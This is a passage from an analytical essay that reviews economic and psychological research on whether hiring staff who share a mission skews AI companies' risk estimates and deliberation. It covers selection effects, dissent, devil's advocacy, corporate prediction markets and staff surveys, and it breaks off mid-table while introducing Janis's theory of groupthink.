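The model also assumes that the employer can see whatever information the official finds, so bias affects how hard officials look but not what they report. A failed test that a colleague can rerun nearly meets this condition, but an overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe does not, because the reviewer's leanings affect the number itself. Prendergast's argument therefore supports using suspicious people to search for evidence more than it supports accepting their final probabilities.

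Employers may not get the bias they want, either. When they can't observe applicants' preferences, the job can attract both the people they most want and those they least want, since both groups care enough about the decisions to want control over them. Higher pay can also lower average effort by drawing in people with little interest in the work, which is a practical concern for Anthropic because of its equity stakes.

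The draft gives the example of a pacifist deciding whether to join the army in wartime. A pacifist who cares only about how many people die might enlist, because they would shoot fewer people than whoever took their place, while one who cannot bear to take part would stay at home. Carlsmith reasons somewhat like the first when he compares the world with and without Anthropic. The worried people who refuse to join OpenAI may be more like the second, and their absence leaves its staff less afraid of AI, on average, than the people qualified to work there.

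### Shared values and different knowledge

Models of effort leave out how colleagues affect one another. Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale examined this in a field study of work teams at a relocation company (Stanford GSB, 1999). There were 92 teams, according to a Scientific American article that Neale co-wrote. The researchers surveyed employees to measure how much the members of each team differed in knowledge, gained through education and experience, and in values and goals. They also collected performance data and supervisors' ratings of matters such as on-time delivery.

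Differences in knowledge led to debate about the task, which Neale thinks organizations should encourage. Differences in values and goals also led to personal conflict, and were potentially the most damaging kind of diversity. Neither kind of difference had a simple, direct effect on performance, which depended on the kind of conflict and how the team handled it. The effects were stronger when the work was complicated and groups had to rely on one another, as they do when an AI company assesses a new model.

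This is good evidence for part of the defenders' case. People who agree about the goal can argue over a test result without suspecting each other's motives. But the useful debate came from differences in knowledge, so the study supports hiring for shared values only if the staff still know and believe different things. Wanting to prevent an AI catastrophe is a value, while thinking that current safety methods will work on stronger models is a belief about facts. If interviewers select for both, the company will lose much of the benefit of debate.

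Even shared values alone may have a drawback. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, a quasi-experiment on work groups, members with similar values had less personal conflict but also less conflict about the task, and some of that lost conflict may have been useful.

Friendship can have a similar effect. Neale and three colleagues asked groups of two friends and a stranger to solve a murder mystery. In half the groups, the stranger had a unique clue and the friends had identical information. In the rest, one of the friends had the unique clue. According to Stanford GSB, groups shared information best when the stranger had the clue. The researchers suspect that friends played down what only they knew to protect the friendship. An employee on a close-knit staff who noticed a danger could play it down for the same reason.

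Adding people with different backgrounds doesn't automatically solve this. *What Differences Make a Difference?*, a review of research on diversity in teams, concludes that most of the evidence supports the pessimistic view that diversity creates social divisions that harm performance. Scientific American's article gives a more favorable view of differences in education and professional background, but only where someone manages the group well. None of this research measured calibration either.

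### Why vigilance can still produce a bad estimate

A team that looks harder for danger may find more of it and still misjudge how likely its warnings are to be right. Suppose a model has 100 suspected weaknesses, of which ten are real. A relaxed team flags ten, and five turn out to be real. A vigilant team flags forty and catches nine of the real ones. If both teams give each weakness they flag a 50% chance of being real, the relaxed team is perfectly calibrated about its list, although it missed half the real weaknesses. The vigilant team missed only one, but fewer than a quarter of its warnings are correct.

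Most companies would rather have the vigilant team, since they can investigate forty warnings and discard the false ones. The team could also learn from feedback to say 20% instead of 50%. But it gets no such feedback about catastrophes, so it could keep overestimating them indefinitely. False alarms also reduce credibility. Carlsmith makes this point about Anthropic, which he thinks should use its "crying danger" points wisely because people take its technical views on misalignment unusually seriously.

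A committed team can also look for the wrong danger. Carlsmith acknowledges an argument that his new job could have this problem. Most of the existential risk from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and writing better instructions would do little to reduce that risk. He thinks the work is worth trying, partly because even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were flawed. He also expects to disagree with colleagues about how much weight to give misalignment relative to other threats, such as authoritarian governments using AI.

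Hiring for commitment to "safety" is useful because it leaves such disagreements open. A company would do better to hire people who fear different dangers, because if it hired only people who feared misalignment, it might study that danger thoroughly and still be unprepared for someone misusing its model.

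## The case that rules and outside checks matter more than who is hired

People who put more weight on rules and outside checks than on hiring argue that a company can misjudge a risk, or ignore a sound judgment, even when almost everyone who works there is careful and well-meaning. They doubt that a company's decisions largely follow from what its employees believe, which critics and defenders of mission-driven hiring both assume.

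### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Kovařík makes this argument in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. He imagines a company with two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, while option B is certain to lose the company 20% of the market. A company that cared only about money would choose A, because a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller loss on average than a certain loss of 20%. Nearly every employee would presumably prefer B. He then describes ways the company could still end up choosing A without anyone planning it.

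Selective hiring can bias a company's internal estimates of risk. Suppose the true risk is 10% and applicants' estimates are spread evenly from zero to 20%, so their average is correct. If the company hires only people who put the risk below 5%, its staff will put it at 2.5% on average. This can happen even if they are all sincere and none of them changed their minds after joining. The company could also end up hiring people who are too shy to object.

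Even employees who see the danger face a coordination problem. If the company dismisses or sidelines anyone who refuses to work on option A, and can find a replacement, an employee who refuses alone loses their position without preventing the harm. Refusing would work if enough colleagues and potential replacements did the same, but they have no easy way to agree on it. Kovařík still advises people to refuse, since replacing them takes time and the replacement is usually less skilled.

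Information can also be split among teams that seldom talk. If recognizing a danger requires knowing three facts, and three teams know one each, every team could honestly report that its own results look fine.

Coordination problems and scattered information would hamper a staff committed to the mission as much as any other staff. An employee who would give up the full value of their stock for safety still can't stop a release alone, or take account of a test result that only another team has. Selective hiring is different because it works through the choice of staff, so it supports the critics of mission-driven hiring as much as it supports the third view.

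Kovařík offers his list as an "existence proof" that a company can be irresponsible even if its employees are responsible. The list doesn't show how AI companies actually behave. He says that, for all he knows, a company's internal dynamics could make it more responsible overall.

The OpenAI employee who replied to him guessed that in practice selective hiring is "very real", but that compartmentalization is probably not a big part of the explanation, at least so far. The employee thought that teams in a growing company stop talking to one another by default, and that even when they do talk, senior managers often have to work hard to change what the teams do. The employee also thought that people seldom lose their jobs for caring about extinction.

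The employee put more weight on promotions and resources, which go to people whose work is obviously useful to the company. If these guesses are right, they count against the view that hiring matters little, because the mechanism the employee was surest about concerns who is hired.

Rules could still help with the other mechanisms. If a named reviewer can halt a release, nobody has to resign to stop it, and a protected reporting channel makes it less risky to object. A company can also require that one group see every test result. Outside bodies can check the reasoning, as some now do for AI companies' risk reports, but such checks are still unusual in published research. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Navaie classified the papers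 alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

### Staff who would rather do something else

Things other than rules can also hold back a manager who wants to ignore the evidence. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) model a decision maker who chooses a project and an implementer who carries it out. The decision maker has information about which project is best that the implementer may lack, and each personally prefers certain projects.

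A manager may want to release an AI model this month when the test results favor waiting. If the engineers also want a release, they will work hard on it, so the manager loses little by ignoring the tests. Engineers who would prefer to wait will put less effort into a release, which makes it more likely to go badly. A manager who foresees this has less to gain from overriding the tests and will follow them more often, even if no engineer objects.

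The engineers' reluctance also makes the manager's decisions more credible, because when the manager goes ahead with a release despite it, they can infer that the evidence was probably good. But reluctant engineers are less motivated than enthusiasts would be, even when releasing the model is the right decision. In Besley and Ghatak's model, employees who believe in the mission work harder. Landier and colleagues find that such enthusiasm also leaves the manager freer to disregard evidence.

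This restraint depends on the manager needing the staff's effort. It would be weaker if large stock holdings made the engineers work just as hard on a release they disliked.

*Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) provides some related evidence from real companies. It treats senior executives as independent of the chief executive if they joined the firm before the chief executive was appointed. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable and to have more managerial slack. However, a troubled firm may replace its chief executive and many senior managers at once, which would produce the same pattern. An executive's joining date is also only a rough guide to whether they will resist the chief executive.

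A company could avoid some of the lost effort by giving skeptics the job of approving projects that other people carry out. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar have also modeled this arrangement at a bank, where a trader picks an asset and a risk manager decides whether to approve it, and they examine when the check may fail. A safety reviewer at an AI company has a similar role, and the check is presumably of little use if executives routinely overrule the reviewer.

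### An adviser who expects a different answer

Landier and colleagues study people with different goals. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, consider an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals but has a different prior, meaning a different belief before seeing the evidence. They assume the adviser is no more skilled than anyone else, so any advantage must come from the disagreement.

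Suppose a manager has to decide how many weeks of testing a model needs. The manager's best guess is 10 weeks, with a variance of 4 (a typical error of two weeks). The manager and an adviser both want to minimize the squared difference between the time allowed and the time needed. The adviser can look for evidence, but the search takes effort and may fail. If it succeeds, the evidence is exactly as reliable as the prior guess, so each person moves halfway from their own guess toward the result.

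In the first case, the adviser also guesses 10 weeks. Without evidence, the adviser expects a squared error of 4. Evidence would cut that to 2, so the adviser gains 2 by finding it.

Suppose an adviser guesses 12 weeks. Without evidence the manager will choose 10, which this adviser thinks is two weeks too short, so the expected squared error is 4 + 2² = 8. With evidence, each of them moves halfway to the result, which leaves them one week apart and reduces the expected squared error to 2 + 1² = 3. Finding evidence is worth 5 to this adviser, because it reduces uncertainty and is also likely to move the manager toward the adviser's view.

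If a search that succeeds with probability p takes 5p² of the adviser's effort, the adviser does best to choose p equal to one-tenth of the evidence's value to them. The like-minded adviser therefore succeeds 20% of the time and the dissenter 50%. The manager benefits from choosing the dissenter even without believing that the dissenter is right. Under the manager's own beliefs, the expected squared error is 3.6 with the like-minded adviser (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2) and 3.0 with the dissenter (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2).

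These figures assume that the manager sees whatever the adviser finds. In the full model, advisers can't falsify evidence but can hide it. Suppose the dissenter finds a result that points to 8 weeks. If the manager saw it, she would choose 9, but the dissenter, averaging 12 and 8, now thinks 10 is right. The manager will choose 10 if she hears nothing, so the dissenter is tempted to hide the result.

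A manager who expects this will take silence as a hint that the adviser found something reassuring, and will choose less than 10 weeks. That gives the dissenter another reason to look for solid evidence, because returning without any now counts against the dissenter's view.

Che and Kartik prove that if advisers' effort were fixed, the manager should always choose a like-minded adviser, who has no reason to hide anything. When effort can vary, some difference of opinion is better than none, because a small difference gives the adviser a useful incentive to search for information and very little incentive to conceal it. But the benefit depends on the manager keeping the final decision, since an adviser who can make the decision has nobody to persuade.

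The paper also distinguishes between disagreeing about the facts and having different preferences. If everyone can see the evidence, an adviser who shares the manager's best guess but prefers more testing has no extra reason to search for evidence, because this adviser doesn't expect it to change the manager's mind. The adviser who searches hardest expects the evidence to favor more testing and also wants more testing regardless. For an AI company, this suggests recruiting some people who think its models are more dangerous than management does. Hiring people who are merely more cautious about the same estimated risk would not have the same effect.

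The company could improve on this with a rule that every test result be recorded where the manager can see it. The dissenter could then no longer hide reassuring results but would still have a reason to search. The rule would not make a like-minded adviser search any harder.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Companies that want disagreement without hiring people who disagree can appoint a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against the majority. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who believe the minority view they argue for.

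In one experiment, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injury victim should receive. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000, and every participant initially favored less than $150,000. The messages each participant read came from a script. Two of the other three people always seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a large payment, or made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

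Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting what they already believed, so the exercise seems to have made them surer of their position.

The other experiment, which Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same dissenting comments in every version. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the assigned view, or known to match it.

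Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. A devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when everyone knew that person believed the arguments. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage, and that people engage differently with someone who can't be persuaded because they are playing a part.

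Her account for general readers doesn't give the size of the differences, and the experiments measured thoughts and solutions rather than the accuracy of estimates.

Other researchers are more favorable to assigned dissent. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research groups performed better with devil's advocacy than with expert advice and no conflict. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a counterproposal, improved performance too. Both sets of findings could be right, since a devil's advocate may be better than no challenge but worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

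Hiring and rules may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked groups of three to divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Some groups contained people with different initial preferences, and some had a devil's advocate. Mixed groups that also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice.

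Nemeth is also doubtful about red teaming, in which teams compete to defeat one another. Her objection seems weaker for red teaming in which testers attack an AI model. If they break a safeguard, their colleagues can inspect the result, so it hardly matters whether the testers expected to succeed. Sincerity should matter more in disputes that no demonstration can settle, such as how likely a catastrophe is.

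### Dissenters who are wrong

A company might hesitate to hire dissenters because many of them will be wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether dissenters help a group even when they are wrong. They cite their experiments from 2000 and 2002 as evidence that dissent makes people more receptive to information that contradicts their preferences. The new experiment also let them check whether groups reached the right answer.

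Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only three of the good points and all three bad points for the best candidate, and all four good points but only two of the bad points for each rival. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. The researchers first asked the students for their individual preferences and used them to form the groups.

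| Group | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for like-minded groups. Members of one like-minded group stated their preferences, found that they agreed and chose their candidate without discussing any facts.

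The benefit of having mistaken dissenters only just reached statistical significance, and about three-quarters of those groups still chose badly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in which disagreement didn't help, with 12% of divided groups finding the best option, against 24% of groups that agreed. The pilot experiment was a more careful test, but it used students who knew a right answer existed. People estimating the risk from a new AI model have no such assurance. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite earlier studies that are more directly relevant to calibration, in which groups with dissent were less overconfident and less prone to underestimate risks.

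The best evidence for rules in this experiment is that every group with full information made the right choice. Sharing the facts therefore worked better than any mixture of opinions. A company that required its teams to pool their test results might gain more than one that hired a few skeptics, but the teams could share only facts that someone had already found and recognized as relevant.

Dissenters can be biased too. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who knew they were in the minority were especially likely to look for information that supported their view if they expected a group discussion, but mostly looked for information against their view if they did not. Those who expected a discussion resemble Che and Kartik's adviser, who hides inconvenient results. A company might therefore get more balanced research from its skeptics by asking for it before they know they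 will have to defend a position.

### Procedures still need people who disagree

Rules can make a company share its evidence and can give a reviewer the power to stop a release. But if Nemeth is right, rules can't reproduce the effects of sincere disagreement among staff who agree with one another. Those effects require someone who actually holds the minority view, and a company that hires only people who share its beliefs about risk may have no such person. So even people who think rules matter most need to care about hiring, at least for the few jobs that involve reviewing the case for a release.

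The company could instead look for disagreement outside. According to Spirituality & Health, the Catholic Church introduced a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects he still improved its scrutiny of the evidence.

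An AI company could likewise bring in a harsh critic without employing them. But if it chooses its own critics, it can favor people who are likely to approve, much as Kovařík fears it will when hiring staff.

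## Whether hiring by belief skews risk estimates before any discussion

Hiring can skew a staff's average estimate of a risk before colleagues have influenced one another. The people who join a company are not a random sample of those who could do the job, because both their decision to join and the company's decision to hire them depend partly on what they already believe about its work. The average estimate can therefore be wrong even if every employee reasons carefully and avoids the wishful reading of evidence that critics of mission-driven hiring fear. Whether it is too low or too high depends on which beliefs the hiring favors.

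### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how organizations fill up with similar people. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes his model as a cycle. People apply to organizations whose members seem like them (attraction), the organization picks applicants who resemble its staff (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider thought the attributes of an organization's people fundamentally determine how it behaves.

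Small effects at each step can combine to change the mix of beliefs among staff substantially. Suppose half of all qualified engineers doubt that a company can build AI safely. If doubters are 20% less likely than others to apply, 20% less likely to get an offer if they apply, and 20% less likely to stay if they accept, they will make up only about a third of the staff (0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and 0.51/1.51 ≈ 34%), even though nobody set out to exclude them.

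The evidence for the model is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test, compared people who had offers from the same two organizations and chose different ones. The two groups differed in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* re-examined data on managerial, professional and technical employees and found no relationship between personality similarity and turnover. Reviewers of the wider literature have been more favorable, but according to *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, a later study that followed organizations over several waves, earlier research had left critical parts of the theory untested.

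All of this work concerns personality. Beliefs about AI could sort people more strongly than personality does, because AI companies publish their views and applicants can read them before applying. But that is a guess, and the weak result for personality is a reason not to assume that sorting by belief is strong.

### What a filter does to the average and the spread

The effect of sorting by belief on a risk estimate is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, so its log-odds are ln(1/9), or about −2.2.

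Suppose the true risk is 10%, and the estimates of everyone qualified for the job are normally distributed in log-odds, centered on the true value with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of these people then put the risk between 4% and 23%, while some put it at 2% and others at 40%.

Suppose that only people who put the risk below 10% join. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is about 0.8 standard deviations below the center, so the staff's average is −2.2 − 0.8 = −3.0, which is odds of about 1 to 20, or 4.8%. If only people who put the risk above 10% join, the average is −1.4, or about 20%.

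Hiring at a company like Anthropic might filter out both very low and very high risk estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny may see little point in a company devoted to safety, and someone who thinks it is enormous may refuse to help build the technology. If the company hires only people whose estimates fall between about 4% and 23%, the two filters cancel out and the average stays at 10%.

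| Who joins | Average estimate | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is qualified | 10% | 1.00 |
| Only those below 10% | 4.8% | 0.60 |
| Only those above 10% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Only those between about 4% and 23% | 10% | 0.54 |

In the last row, the staff are right on average, but the spread of estimates has fallen by almost half, so they agree with one another far more than equally qualified people outside do. The filter would produce similar agreement if the true risk were different. Suppose the true risk is 30% and outside estimates center on 30%, but the company still hires only people whose estimates fall between 4% and 23%. Its staff will average about 14%. If the true risk is 3% and outside estimates center on 3%, the staff will average about 7%, so a tenfold difference in the risk produces only a twofold difference in their average estimate.

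An outsider who doesn't know about the filter might treat employees as a random sample of experts. If she polls 25 of them when the true risk is 30%, her 95% confidence interval will typically be about 12% to 16%. Polling more employees would only narrow the range around the wrong number. She would learn more by polling people who turned down an offer or failed the interview.

These results rest on several assumptions:

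- Qualified people are right on average. If the whole field underrates the risk, a company that hires only the more worried half might end up closer to the truth than everyone else.
- The filter is sharp. Real interviewers get only a rough idea of what applicants think. If an interviewer's impression of how worried people are has a correlation of 0.5 with their actual estimates, hiring the half who seem least worried lowers the average to about 7%, not 4.8%.
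- Belief is unrelated to knowledge. The people who have studied a danger longest may be the most worried about it, or the least, and then a filter on belief also changes how much the staff know.
- Nobody changes their mind after joining.

The averages are also averages of log-odds, turned back into percentages. Averaging the percentages directly would give somewhat higher figures.

The example explains why critics and defenders of mission-driven hiring can both be right about selection. Hiring people who fear the technology raises the average risk estimate, and hiring people who are confident that the work is worth doing probably lowers it. A company that selects for both may get an average close to that of the field, but with a consensus that deserves less trust than it seems to.

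### Why people overrate what they choose

Faith in one particular company creates a different problem, which can occur even if the company screens nobody. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considers people who start with different beliefs and each choose the action they think most likely to succeed. An action can look best to someone because it is good or because they overestimate it. So, on average, people overestimate the options they pick, even if they don't overestimate options in general. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

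Suppose three AI companies each actually have a 50% chance of handling powerful AI safely. An engineer's estimate for each company is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and her three errors are independent. She joins the company she rates highest. Her highest estimate is 60% unless all three are 40%, which has a one in eight chance of happening. On average, then, engineers give the company they join a 57.5% chance (7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40%). Because their estimates average 50% across all three companies, they give the other two an average of about 46%.

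The staff of each company would therefore think their own employer safer than its rivals, even though all three are equally safe and nobody has lied or engaged in wishful thinking. This may partly explain why employees at competing AI companies each believe that their own company would use power best.

An engineer who chose among the same companies by salary would rate her employer's safety at 50% on average, because her errors about safety didn't affect her choice. She would probably overestimate the salary's prospects of growing. In this respect, hiring for belief should produce worse judgment than hiring for pay, whether or not a cause distorts people's reasoning more than money does.

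The size of the effect depends on how much people's estimates vary and how many options they compare. With two companies instead of three, the average would be 55%. If one company really were much safer than the others, most people would choose it for good reason and the exaggeration would be smaller. A person who understood the problem could also lower her estimate of the company she rated highest. The people in Van den Steen's model don't do this, because each considers their own starting beliefs correct and thinks only the others have overrated their choices.

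Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to their own choices, blame their failures on outside factors, and be too sure of their estimates. In *Skill or Luck?*, an earlier working paper of his, an outsider gives such people less credit for skill when they succeed and more blame when they fail than they give themselves. A safety team that reasoned this way would treat a clean release as proof that its safeguards work and an incident as bad luck, so it would be slow to discover that it had overrated its employer.

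Testing theories like these requires data on what employees predict. Google, Ford and Koch Industries are among the few companies that have collected such predictions and let economists study them.

### Prediction markets inside Google, Ford and Koch

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, traders collectively give the event roughly a 60% chance. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets in which employees bet on matters that affected their employer. Google's market ran from April 2005 to September 2007, had 1,465 traders and was open to all employees. They bet with artificial money, which the company turned into tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Many questions concerned the company's quarterly goals, such as whether a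 product would launch on time or how many people would use Gmail.

In Google's prediction markets, employees overpriced contracts on the best outcome for the company by about 10 percentage points on average, after Cowgill and Zitzewitz allowed for other pricing errors. Most of this optimism came from deadlines, where employees overpriced contracts by about 24 points. The estimates imply that a project priced at a 60% chance of finishing on time had a real chance of about a third. In markets on product quality and demand, the bias was smaller and could have been due to chance. On news from outside the company, traders underpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 11 points.

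So employees were most hopeful about what they and their colleagues controlled. If staff at AI companies are similar, they could be realistic or even gloomy about AI in general while expecting too much of their own safeguards.

People hired more recently made more optimistic trades, as did friends of the people working on the project. Project members appeared similarly optimistic, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Employees at Google's headquarters tended to be less optimistic, and programmers made more profitable trades than others. A company that wants an accurate forecast about a project would apparently do better to ask experienced technical staff who work on something else.

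The new hires' optimism fits the idea that people join companies they overrate, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention that employees may choose an employer partly because they are optimistic about its future. But they favor a simpler explanation, inexperience. Most of Google's recruits at the time came straight from university and may have mistaken the company's targets for forecasts, even though Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet only 65% of the time. The study had no data on people who had turned Google down, so it can't separate inexperience from selection.

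Some of the optimism may also have been strategic, since an employee could bet on a project to impress management. But the optimism rose and fell with the company's share price. After a 2% rise in Google's stock, traders priced good outcomes 3 or 4 points higher, and the effect disappeared within a couple of days. That looks more like mood than strategy. The finding is about morale and perhaps money, and has some relevance to a company like Anthropic, whose staff now own listed shares.

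The bias began at around 20 points and had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. Experienced and successful traders bet against the optimists, and traders who did badly tended to stop trading. This is encouraging, but Google's traders found out every quarter whether they had been right. An AI company could get similar feedback by running markets on whether outside testers will break a safeguard, or on how a new model will score on a test of dangerous abilities, but it can't get such feedback on whether a catastrophe will occur.

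Rapid growth can also bring optimism back. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees joined during that year, so the average employee may stay as inexperienced as before even as individuals learn.

Ford restricted its markets to staff with relevant expertise. Its sales forecasts were fairly accurate, but when employees predicted which new car features would appeal to focus groups, they overpriced the features by about 11 points on average. Ford's traders could express optimism only by buying, so the overpricing may partly reflect a preference for buying over selling. The version of the paper published two years later, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), singles out only Google's optimism. Koch's 57 hand-picked traders showed almost no bias. They were betting on outcomes they had no part in producing, such as commodity prices and elections.

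Even with these flaws, the markets forecast better than the alternatives. At Ford, the sales markets had a mean squared error about 25% lower than the company's expert forecaster, although the sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference. At Google, the error was 27% lower than for forecasts based on product managers' expectations, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A group of employees who lean toward optimism can still forecast better than one expert, as long as those who disagree can lower the forecast.

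Managers don't always welcome a prediction market's forecasts. Google's market repeatedly predicted that the company would fail to fill a senior post. One executive joked to the staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then explained how the plan had changed, and Google filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases outside Google in which senior managers had a market closed or limited after it forecast problems with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle.

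The study shows that employees can arrive with a measurable bias, and that frequent feedback can remove it. But none of the three companies was trying to estimate the chance of serious harm, and the study doesn't report whether any of them hired for belief in a mission.

### Who joins AI companies, and who stays away

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The interviews covered the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement.

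Current company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that point, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants at the companies said one reason was that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. This is the attraction step of Schneider's model.

These believers expect rapid progress in AI, and they still take its risks seriously. Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and those who expressed little concern were largely academics. If the companies recruit people who expect AI to become very powerful soon, they may be getting staff who rate this danger higher than their former colleagues do. Critics of mission-driven hiring would predict the opposite, at least for the technology as a whole.

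Factors other than selection could also explain the divide. One participant pointed to experience, saying that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved wrong. Culture is another possible explanation. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to talk about self-improving AI, while a doctoral student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More skeptical participants thought that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

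The study can't be used to compare these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Many came through personal contacts and referrals. The researchers also used Claude, made by one of the companies in the study, to sort participants' positions into categories.

Another filter works in the opposite direction. The OpenAI employee who replied to Kovařík described very worried people staying away from the company or leaving it under stress. Some resignations have been public, but the people who never apply may matter more to a company's risk estimates, since nobody inside can notice that they are missing.

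Together, the two accounts suggest that AI companies gain people who expect rapid progress and lose some of those who most fear its consequences. The staff who remain could be right about how soon AI will have a dangerous ability and still underestimate the probability of disaster once it does. But both accounts are impressions, and they come from different settings.

The OpenAI employee added that recruits from Google and Amazon bring their old employers' habits and cluster in "googletowns" and "amazontowns". Schneider's cycle takes time, and a company that doubles every year may hire different kinds of people faster than they leave. That would make its staff less alike, though not necessarily more worried.

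### When a difference in belief is not a bias

A large gap between what a company's staff expect and what everyone else expects doesn't prove that hiring has distorted the staff's judgment. In Anthropic's August 2026 survey, for example, 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The survey put mostly the same questions to 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults.

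For selection alone to produce that gap, people who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who don't. (The odds of expecting one are 91 to 9 among staff and 39 to 61 among the public, a ratio of about 16.) That isn't absurd, since an AI company recruits mainly from technical fields, where such expectations are presumably more common. But judging Anthropic's hiring would require comparing its staff with similar engineers who work elsewhere, and the survey compares them with the public.

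Sacher and colleagues think Anthropic's staff and US adults differ mainly in their experience of AI. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, but 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. People who have seen such savings have reason to expect further savings.

Some of the gaps may not be disagreements. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Respondents were answering about their own jobs, so a programmer and a nurse could give very different answers and both be correct. The question about a Nobel-level discovery, by contrast, has the same answer for everyone.

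In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff have different expectations of what AI will be able to do, but they don't seem to have an unusual theory of how it affects the labor market. This difference has a large effect on the economic growth their answers imply. When Sacher and colleagues put people's answers into an economic model, the median US growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

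If the same is true of risk, reviewers who check the logic of a company's safety argument might find nothing wrong with it. They would have to ask which of its premises the staff learned from evidence and which they already believed when they applied.

Anthropic could help to answer this by surveying recruits before their first day and asking them the same questions a year later. If their answers already differed from outsiders' at the start, that would point to selection. If the gap grew over the year, that would point to experience or the influence of colleagues. Surveying people who declined an offer would show more directly whom the company is missing. Finding out whether staff are biased, rather than just different, would still require comparing their forecasts with what happened, so the surveys should include some questions that events will settle within months.

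## Whether groups that share a goal deliberate worse

Critics of mission-driven hiring expect people who joined a company with the same beliefs to agree too soon when they make judgments together. Most versions of this worry go back to groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when a group's desire to agree overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives.

### Janis's theory

Janis developed the theory from case histories, and according to The Psychologist he apparently thought experiments and surveys rather sterile. In 1972 he compared two decisions he thought good, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, with four American policy failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defenses, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Ten years later he added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example.

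In the finished theory, certain antecedents make members seek agreement. This produces symptoms within the group, which then decides badly in particular ways.

| Stage | What Janis listed |
|---|---|
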